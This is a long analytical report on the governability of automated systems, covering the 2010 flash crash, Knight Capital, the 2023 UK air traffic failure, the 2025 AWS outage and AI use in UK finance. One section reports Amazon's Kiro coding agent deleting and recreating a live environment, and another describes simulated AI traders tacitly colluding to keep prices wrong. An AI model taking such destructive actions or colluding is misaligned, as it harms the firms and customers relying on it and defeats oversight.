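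High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts at first. From about 2:41 they were reselling them, competing with the fund manager's program for buyers. Then they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

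The program's rule treated this churning the same as real demand. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then swap contracts until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although nobody new wants to buy.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All the investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 in total, while those buying to hold had bought about 50,000. Other traders had to take the remaining 30,000. Some of them bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

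At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to rise, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy had software that paused when prices moved too far, so that staff could investigate. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some of the remaining quotes were placeholders, at a cent or at $100,000, which nobody had expected to use. Orders to sell at any price were matched with the one-cent bids, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent. Most prices were close to normal again by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but only those at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2:40, so an investor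 who had sold at half price got nothing back.

### Why a five-second pause worked

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. When buyers are scarce, one such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, and so on. The exchange's Stop Logic software checked for such chains and stopped matching buyers with sellers if the waiting stop-loss orders would have led to trades outside a permitted price range. According to IFM (2011), a training body for the futures industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. Offers to buy could therefore build up before the next sale.

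Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a crash or ring the fund manager, and most of the new orders probably came from other programs. But the pause didn't require anyone to know what was wrong, and it would have worked the same way for a typing error as for a huge sale. In terms of Ashby's law, one response was enough for many different disturbances because they all called for a little time. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, which people still dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel.

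The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is good but not conclusive. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and had an interest in praising its own software, urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits in the share markets. E-mini and share prices did fall together until the pause, when the E-mini stopped falling but shares, which had no such mechanism, kept going down. The SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause, in slides for a meeting with the CFTC that May. However, this was a single event, and a mechanism that trips at extreme prices will sometimes trip just as the market is about to turn anyway. Still, the big seller hadn't stopped selling, so the pause seems the most likely explanation.

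### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router was a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A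 technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

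Senior staff saw positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But that account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

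Of the five conditions for practical governability, understanding failed most clearly. Staff could see, though not well, that something was wrong, and their wrong diagnosis made it worse. They had 45 minutes, which was plenty of time to disconnect the router but very little to find a fault in code that nobody had used for nine years. Knight had some means of stopping the orders, since it eventually did, but it had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system and no automatic control that would do it. Stopping would have been cheap by comparison, because Knight would have lost only a morning's business from the router, and customers could have used the brokers that handled the other nine-tenths of the market. The warehouse manager knew what to do but couldn't afford to do it, whereas Knight's staff didn't understand the problem well enough to realise that they should stop.

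An automatically enforced limit would have helped Knight much more than a better engineer. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account involved, but no software enforced it, and the unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, over 3,300 times the limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered in under a second. Even a $200 million limit, loose enough to cause few false alarms, would have triggered after about 80 seconds. If the loss grew in proportion to the positions, that would have reduced it to around $14 million.

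### Limits set in advance

The SEC had already required such limits. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, makes brokers block certain orders before they reach an exchange, including those that are too large, wildly priced or apparently duplicated, or that would take the firm past a set amount of capital. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he hadn't noticed the difference. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The fine was under 3 per cent of what the accident cost,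 so it probably gave careful brokers little extra reason to obey. Such a rule is useful mainly when inspectors check that the limits can stop orders.

American share markets also adopted price bands, which began to take effect in 2013. For many large companies, the band is 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. During normal trading, this rule prevents a sale at one cent like Accenture's in 2010. Separate circuit breakers stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

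All these devices automatically enforce limits that people set while things are calm. Staff could never have approved Knight's 1,500 trades a second one at a time, but they could have decided the night before how much money the router could put at risk. Setting limits in advance restores real control, which is evidence against the view that speed alone must make a system impossible for people to govern.

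Limits can be badly chosen, though. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused more than 1,200 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares, and the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole share market and suspended it within a week, after falls of 7 per cent had ended trading early on two days. Critics blamed the breaker, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes. Halts also suit trading better than other parts of finance. An investor can usually wait fifteen minutes to sell a share, but stopping a country's card payments for a day would leave people unable to buy food or fuel.

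### How much freedom firms give AI

The checks described above would also work on an AI trader, because they examine the order and not the reasoning behind it. So far, British firms seldom let AI agents place orders by themselves. On 26 October, the Bank of England published the latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which it produced with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British conduct regulator. The survey found that 86 per cent of 196 firms used AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of the firms gave the detailed answers about agents.

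| What firms let AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row, and the 2 per cent in the last row is about two firms. Even counting plans for the next year, no more than 9 per cent of firms expected to have agents that execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the figures describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector. The figures also cover only agents, so they might omit a learned model that sets prices inside an ordinary trading program.

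The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2 per cent were fully autonomous. This 2 per cent is a share of uses, while the other 2 per cent figure is a share of firms, so we can't compare them to judge whether autonomy has grown.

Firms' limited understanding of their AI is a bigger weakness. In 2024 nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. In the 2026 survey, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did for systems they had bought, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). For bought systems, most relied on the supplier's assurances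 and the contract. Bought systems made up 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024.

Firms increasingly doubt that a person can check what an agent does case by case. At meetings described in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, Hong Kong's securities regulator found that 30 per cent of the institutions it surveyed in summer 2026 already used AI agents, some in work related to trading. The regulator similarly wants controls to match an agent's permissions and potential impact, instead of requiring human approval for every action. This approach depends on firms monitoring their agents. In the British survey, 94 per cent of firms had policies or standards for AI, but DIGIT reports that only about half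 carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

### Traders that learn to collude

A price band catches orders at obviously wrong prices, but it doesn't stop AI traders that have learned to profit by keeping a price slightly wrong. In the 2025 working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which traders did this without any agreement or communication.

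In this market, a few speculators know what an asset is really worth. Other people trade at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total orders without knowing who sent them. When a speculator buys a lot on good news, the price rises towards the true value, leaving less profit to make.

Two speculators can earn more if both hold back, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they buy x and y units, their profits are x(10 − x − y) and y(10 − x − y). If they competed, they would each buy 3.33 units and earn $11.11. If both held back to 2.5 units, they would each earn $12.50, and the price would stop $5 short of the true value instead of $3.33. But if only one held back, the other could buy 3.75 units and earn $14.06. Human traders would normally need some understanding with each other to keep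 holding back.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

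Here α sets how fast the program learns and ρ sets how much weight it gives future profits. The rule includes nothing about other traders, yet the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competing speculators would have, while prices reflected less of the programs' information.

The programs came to collude in two ways. Where there was little random trading and the market maker's pricing left room for it, they learned a kind of punishment. If the price suggested that one of them had traded too heavily, they all traded heavily for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. In noisier or more efficient markets, they colluded through a flaw in learning that the economists call "artificial stupidity". Large orders have more variable profits, so a program that tries one may have bad luck. Suppose it values a large order at 12 and a small one at 11, and α is 0.1. Ignoring future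 profits, a single loss of 8 reduces the first estimate to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10. The program now prefers the small order and may rarely try the large one again, so it doesn't correct the low estimate. If every program has the same flaw, they all end up trading cautiously.

The simulation shows that collusion can arise without anyone intending it, which is a problem for regulators who look for messages or agreements. It doesn't show how often this happens in real markets. The simulated market had a few similar programs, which learned over a very large number of rounds under fixed rules. Real traders use different methods, new firms can enter when profits are high, and conditions may change before a program has learned much. An agent built on a language model also learns differently from a Q-learning table. To find out whether real traders collude in this way, researchers would need order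 records from real firms, ideally from before and after they adopted learning systems.

### Shared models and suppliers

Traders can also act together because they use the same technology. If many firms ask the same model what to do when prices fall, they may all sell at once, which economists call herding. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations that will look at herding and is working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. In November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control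 AI agents, whether alone or in groups, and that common technologies and providers were connecting financial firms more closely.

In the 2026 survey, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the supplier relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of AI models for 54 per cent. These are shares of relationships, so they don't measure how much of the financial system would stop if one supplier failed. A survey from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covering firms, AI vendors and authorities in 151 countries, found that 69 per cent of respondents relied on OpenAI. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that only 24 per cent of the financial authorities surveyed collected data on how firms were adopting AI. The others would struggle to tell which firms a fault at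 one supplier might affect.

Finance starts to resemble the food warehouse here, because customers gain little by switching to a rival that depends on the same supplier. Lewis Silkin reports that many British firms rated their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, and that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving, although some laws now require firms to have one. A bank can set a spending limit on an AI agent in an afternoon, but it would need far longer to move its fraud checks and customer accounts to another supplier, and it doesn't know how long if it has never tried.

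## Logistics: the British air traffic control failure of August 2023

At 8:32 a.m. on Monday 28 August 2023, a program that prepares flight plans for air traffic controllers stopped working. It was a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation. Engineers took almost six hours to get the program running again, and a flight already over the Atlantic can't be put on hold during a repair the way a share sale can. More than 700,000 passengers had their flights cancelled or delayed, and some didn't get home until the end of the week.

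The program belongs to NATS, the company that controls aircraft over the United Kingdom. It was rule-based automation, not AI. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), from a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority, the aviation regulator. NATS published its own investigation, with an hour-by-hour record of the day.

### Two places called DVL

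Before a flight, the airline files a plan listing the points the aircraft will pass over, called waypoints. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries on the route. The NATS program works out which part of the route lies in British airspace and passes that part to the controllers' system.

The plan that arrived at 8:32 was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The program found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It could accept only an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, so the program rejected them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. Eurocontrol had added Deauville too, but the program accepted it because the original plan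 contained a different point with the same code, Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The program now had a route that left British airspace long before entering it. Its designers had made it disconnect itself when it produced an impossible result, so that controllers would never see corrupt data. NATS told the panel that this was the safest choice, because the software couldn't detect whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel still thought the software should have been designed to handle such data better, for example by setting the bad plan aside.

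More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, but NATS found that six conditions had to coincide to cause this failure. The program had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without all six occurring together. NATS had foreseen the general problem, and its design document described how to handle duplicates, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, mistakenly left that logic out of the software.

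In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version and discovered that it would have sent the nonsensical route to a person and carried on running. It had a separate check for this, which NATS hadn't known about and which disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021. NATS didn't examine the code, and the regulator audited neither version because it expected little effect on safety. So although the program consisted of rules that a person could read, nobody at NATS knew that an important one was missing.

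The backup took over at once, received the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software, so this was a common-mode failure. NATS uses different software for the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said that doing so elsewhere would cost too much to develop and check. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had stopped the main system.

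### Calculating fallback capacity

In a busy hour the program handled 700 to 800 flight plans. Staff typing them in by hand could manage about 60. Taking the upper figure,

fallback capacity = manual rate ÷ normal rate = 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5 per cent.

At the peak rate of 900 plans an hour, the share that staff could enter by hand falls to 6.7 per cent. The seven terminals at the control centre in Swanwick, Hampshire, were meant only for correcting the few plans that the program rejected. A second centre at Prestwick in Scotland also had terminals, but its staff hadn't trained to enter whole plans. All the incoming data came out of one printer, and staff had to convert it into another format as they typed.

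These percentages are for flight plans, not flights. NATS first limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, which it put at about 75 per cent of expected demand, so demand was roughly 480 an hour. By 1 p.m. the limit was 30, or about 6 per cent of that demand. Yet around three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated. Plans processed before the failure kept traffic moving through the morning, the limits lasted only seven hours, and they didn't apply to aircraft already in the air or coming from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. Staff also exempted 365 flights one by one. A figure for fallback capacity is therefore hard to interpret without a unit and a duration.

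NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could raise manual processing to 80 per cent of the automatic rate. It argued that they would make more errors, and the panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff could prevent all of that cost, they would save money only if such failures happened more than once every seven to nine years.

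NATS faced a different calculation because it expected a penalty of about £1.8 million, around 2 per cent of the total cost. Airlines lost about £65 million. This is the trap from the adoption game, in which others bear most of the loss. The panel asked the regulator to strengthen NATS's incentives.

### Two useful hours of stored plans

The controllers' system always holds the plans for the next four hours, so its stored plans would last until 12:32, but NATS had much less time than that to repair the program. Stored plans go out of date as aircraft change speed, height, route or departure time, and after about two hours there are more changes than staff can enter by hand. Many flights also take off hours before they reach Britain, so NATS has to announce limits before it needs them. It announced the first limits at 10:45, two hours and 13 minutes after the failure, and they took effect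 at 11:00.

Engineers isolated the cause at 12:58, after four hours and 26 minutes, and had the program running at 14:27, after another hour and 29 minutes of repair and testing. The diagnosis alone took twice the time available, though the repair would have fitted within it. When diagnosis and repair together outlast the useful life of the store, the service drops to whatever people can do by hand until the repair is finished.

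NATS thinks storing more flight plans would achieve little, because the extra plans would be the most out of date by the time anyone used them. Diagnosing the fault faster would help more.

### Why the diagnosis took so long

The bad plan stayed at the front of the queue in a separate switch that passes messages to the program, because the switch removes a message only when the program confirms that it has dealt with it. Each time engineers reconnected the two, the switch sent the plan again and the program shut down again.

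Staff had created a second queue to hold back new messages and believed nothing was now reaching the program. They therefore ruled out the actual cause, a single bad flight plan, and looked for a more complicated fault. The log showed that the program had stopped but didn't identify the plan responsible.

The engineers on site, who each cover 50 to 60 systems, tried restarting the software at 8:59. A specialist on call at home then helped remotely. At 10:12 they agreed he should come in to restart the hardware, and he arrived at 11:47, after sitting in traffic. The restarts failed. A more senior specialist joined at 11:53 and called the manufacturer at 12:39.

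Frequentis Comsoft had built both the switch and the program, and within 20 minutes its engineers had a plan to move the stuck message into another queue, although nobody yet knew why the message had stopped the program. A server then added to the delay by rejecting an engineer's correct password because it had no copy of the password database.

Calling the manufacturer earlier would have helped, but the program was only working one hour and 48 minutes after the call. At that pace, someone would have had to call by 8:57 to avoid the 10:45 announcement, before anyone had tried restarting the software. The deadline was probably even earlier, because NATS had already ruled out several causes by the time it called. Having the on-call specialist on site wouldn't have been enough either, since NATS calculates that without his journey the solution would not have come until 11:23.

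NATS had the authority to change its own system, but on the day it couldn't do so without another company's expertise. The manufacturer told the panel that it wouldn't have been reasonable to expect NATS's engineers to find the fault alone. NATS runs about 270 systems and called it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of how they fit together. It classed the lack of such a map as a minor finding, but the panel rightly called it a major one, since the fault lay in how two systems interacted. No single person was in charge of the whole incident, so nobody was responsible for noticing that the manufacturer still hadn't heard about it after two hours.

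### Safe aircraft, stranded passengers

NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure. Controllers rely on accurate flight plans to identify aircraft and foresee conflicts between them, so NATS cut traffic to the number of flights whose plans staff could update by hand. The limit fell from 360 flights an hour at 11:00 to 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. Staff entered changes for aircraft already flying before they entered plans for those still on the ground.

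Controllers could keep every aircraft safe, but they lost practical governability because they had no means of providing the service that airlines and passengers depended on. NATS could always respond safely, even without knowing what was wrong, because aircraft that hadn't taken off could stay on the ground. The five-second pause in the flash crash also worked without a diagnosis, but it cost traders almost nothing, whereas cutting air traffic stranded people across Europe.

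About 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. One woman stranded abroad with her child spent £900 on hotels, taxis, clothes and food, and her airline offered to refund only the price of the original flight. Freight was only lightly affected, because most cargo flights operate at night.

The disruption continued long after the fault was fixed because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. NATS lifted the last limits at 18:03, but at 20:30 Gatwick was expecting four arrivals an hour instead of about 20, because airlines had changed their schedules without knowing when the limits would end. NATS held its first conference call with airlines more than three hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News. Airlines told the panel that even an alert about a problem that might not disrupt flights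 would have helped them prepare.

### What changed afterwards

On 6 September NATS (2023) announced that it had a solution in place to prevent a recurrence, which at that point consisted of new instructions for engineers and filters to catch similar flight plans. The permanent software fix followed on the night of 18 September. NATS also corrected the password procedure, replaced its conference-call system, and began reviewing when staff should call in a manufacturer.

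The panel made 34 recommendations, including having more skilled engineers on site in busy periods, reviewing which backups run the same software, and holding regular rehearsals with airlines and airports. The Civil Aviation Authority said it would work with NATS to ensure the program could also handle errors nobody had specified. That matters more than the correction for duplicate names, because the next failure will probably have another cause, and staff still can't type in more than 60 plans an hour.

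NATS plans to replace the program and the controllers' flight-data system in 2030, after missing earlier target dates in the 2000s and 2015. The panel understood that by then the staff who know the old systems well enough to maintain them will have retired. If the replacement is late again, NATS may struggle to repair even a familiar fault.

### What a learned system would change

A model trained on millions of past routes might well have handled this plan correctly, because flights to Paris don't leave British airspace in North Dakota. One of the main attractions of machine learning is that it can cope with odd inputs that no programmer listed. But the model might also have sent controllers a plausible but incorrect exit point without raising an alarm, whereas the old program at least stopped. Engineers could keep that protection by adding a written rule, such as one that rejects any route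 that ends before it begins. They would still have to choose whether a rejected plan should stop the whole system or be set aside.

If the system had been a learned model, its lack of readable rules would have made little difference on the day. Engineers restored the service by moving a message from one queue to another, without knowing why it had caused trouble, and that would have worked just as well. The lack of rules would have mattered more in the following weeks, when NATS and the manufacturer could trace the failure to missing logic, add it and test the result. A learned model would have had no missing line to find. They could have retrained it on examples of duplicate names, but would then have had to check that it still handled all the other flight plans properly. An identical copy of the model would also have been no better as a backup than an identical copy of the old program.

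Fallback capacity and repair time are calculated the same way for AI. Suppose the supermarket chain's warehouse uses a learned system to plan its lorry routes overnight, and shops change so many orders that the plans are useless by noon. If the system fails at 6 a.m., the company has six hours to repair it. If only the supplier can repair it and the work takes ten hours, the remaining clerks have to plan routes by hand for the last four hours, while most of the lorries stay in the yard. A trial run without the software on a quiet day would also show how long the supplier takes to respond.

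## Communications: the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 and shared suppliers

NATS needed another company's engineers to repair its flight-planning program. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, itself ran the system that failed on 20 October 2025 and employed the people who understood it, but the outage still lasted fourteen and a half hours.

Cloud companies rent out computers and storage, so a firm can run a website or app without owning a data centre. When AWS's systems in northern Virginia failed, the messaging service Signal went down for hours, along with Amazon's own film and music streaming, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that ChatGPT went down too.

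The automation that failed was rule-based, not AI. The details come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Customers can check its times against their own records, but they must rely on AWS's account of the cause.

### How two copies of a program deleted an address

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its other services. To reach it, a computer looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of load balancers, the machines that distribute traffic. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and has to change them whenever it adds machines or one breaks, so it automates the work with two programs. The Planner produces plans for which load balancers should get traffic, and the Enactor applies the latest plan to DNS. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate places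 in case one site fails.

Shortly before midnight on 19 October, Pacific time, one copy of the Enactor was running unusually slowly. The trouble then developed in four steps:

1. The slow copy had checked, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in use. It never repeated the check.
2. While it struggled, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another copy of the Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
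3. The slow copy finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The fast copy, having finished, deleted all the plans that were much older than its own. One of these was now the plan in use.

One Enactor, a program that updates DynamoDB's address records, was running late and replaced the current plan with an old one. Another Enactor then deleted the old plans, including the one now in use. This emptied the address record, so any computer that looked up DynamoDB got no answer. Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

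Unlike the identical NATS backup, AWS's three Enactors failed because they interfered with each other. The extra copies protected DynamoDB against losing a site, but they also made this fault possible.

### Twelve more hours

The record disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, or 7:48 on Monday morning in London. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes later. NATS took more than five times as long to isolate its fault. Amazon's engineers had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., but this was less than a fifth of the way through the outage, because services that relied on DynamoDB had developed separate faults.

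| AWS service | What it does | Trouble began | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Stores data | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. |
| EC2 | Rents out virtual computers | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. |
| Lambda | Runs customers' code on demand | 11:51 p.m. | 2:15 p.m. |
| Connect | Runs call centres | 11:56 p.m. | 1:20 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | Shares out customers' traffic | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. |

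Virtual computers that customers had already started kept running throughout, but AWS couldn't start new ones. AWS can start a virtual computer on a physical server only if a management program holds a "lease" on that server. The program renews each lease by checking the server every few minutes, and these checks used the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases slowly ran out.

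When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew so many leases that each attempt timed out and went back into the queue, so the program made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers proceeded carefully. At 4:14 a.m. they cut the flow of new work and began restarting the program's machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

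New computers then started without a working network connection because hours of undelivered network settings had piled up. A health checker, a program that removes faulty machines from service, tested these computers before their settings had arrived. It took some healthy machines out of service, then put them back when they passed the next test. An automatic safeguard also began moving traffic away from whole sites, which removed still more working capacity. At 9:36 engineers switched off that safeguard, which stopped the connection errors it had caused.

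People who rang companies using Connect heard busy tones or silence. For almost three hours, AWS's customers couldn't open a support request. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account details was giving it wrong information, which locked legitimate users out. AWS had designed the support centre to keep working if that system failed to respond, but hadn't allowed for a wrong response.

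Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could keep using them, although the copies fell out of sync with those in Virginia. But some customers in other regions couldn't sign in to manage their systems. Some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, also couldn't run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because Redshift checked their credentials in Virginia.

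### What AWS could still control

AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It also promised to limit how much capacity the health checker could remove at once and to test how the lease system recovers.

AWS calls this automation crucial, yet the company switched it off everywhere without shutting DynamoDB down. This is good evidence that AWS could govern the automation in practice. Its summary doesn't give the number of staff needed to manage the records without the Planner and Enactors, so it is unknown how much work running without them takes.

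During the outage, AWS had the authority and the experts, but the automation emptied the record before anyone could act, and some of the tools engineers needed had failed along with DynamoDB. They got key internal tools working again only by 1:15 a.m. A faster repair would probably have shortened the later recovery too, since fewer leases would have run out. But AWS's ownership of every part of the system didn't mean that anyone had worked out in advance how the parts would behave when they all restarted together.

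The same could happen to a company that uses AI agents to run its systems, and the agents might be unavailable when it needs them. A customer that relied on ChatGPT to diagnose its AWS problems that Monday could have lost access to ChatGPT at the same time as its own website went down.

### Amazon's outages linked to AI tools

Amazon also lets AI agents change its software. In mid-December 2025, engineers allowed Kiro, an AWS coding agent, to make changes to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment the service ran in, and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* takes this account from the *Financial Times*, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters in February 2026.

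Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one region. The Decoder reports that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the agent had the same permissions, and that nobody else had to approve the change. After the event, Amazon made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems.

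These explanations are compatible. The permissions set how much damage anyone could do, and the agent chose the action that caused the damage. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have stopped a careless person as well as a careless agent. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check that, outsiders would need to know the number of failures per thousand changes for agents and for engineers separately.

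Employees also described an outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to pay or see prices. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four severe incidents in a week, and that someone deleted the note's reference to AI before the meeting it was written for.

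Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. This may be an example of automation bias, though reading the old wiki directly could also have misled an engineer. Amazon added that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims, and denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

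NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, with two reviews before each change. That could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the reviews apply to all changes, whether people or AI wrote them.

Amazon has acknowledged two incidents in which engineers used AI tools, one at AWS and one in its online store. Both were much smaller than the October 2025 failure, which involved no AI. Amazon has not confirmed that faulty AI-written code caused any outage.

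### One cause, many failures

Inside AWS, the October failure spread from one service to the next. Signal and ChatGPT had a common-mode failure, because both relied on AWS and neither relied on the other.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a wider common-mode failure on 19 July 2024. The fault was in ordinary code, not an AI model. Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers already affected, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all those running Windows. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The hospital group Mass General Brigham in Boston called off non-urgent operations, and Capitec, a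 large South African bank, had disruptions across the country. These organisations had very little in common apart from CrowdStrike's software.

#### The beta-factor model

Nuclear industry engineers developed a simple way to calculate how much a shared cause of failure weakens a backup. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail on a given day with probability p = 0.01. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about once in 27 years.

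Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that stops both. This share is called beta (β), so β = 0.1. Both systems fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail separately:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

= 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)²

= 0.001 + 0.000081

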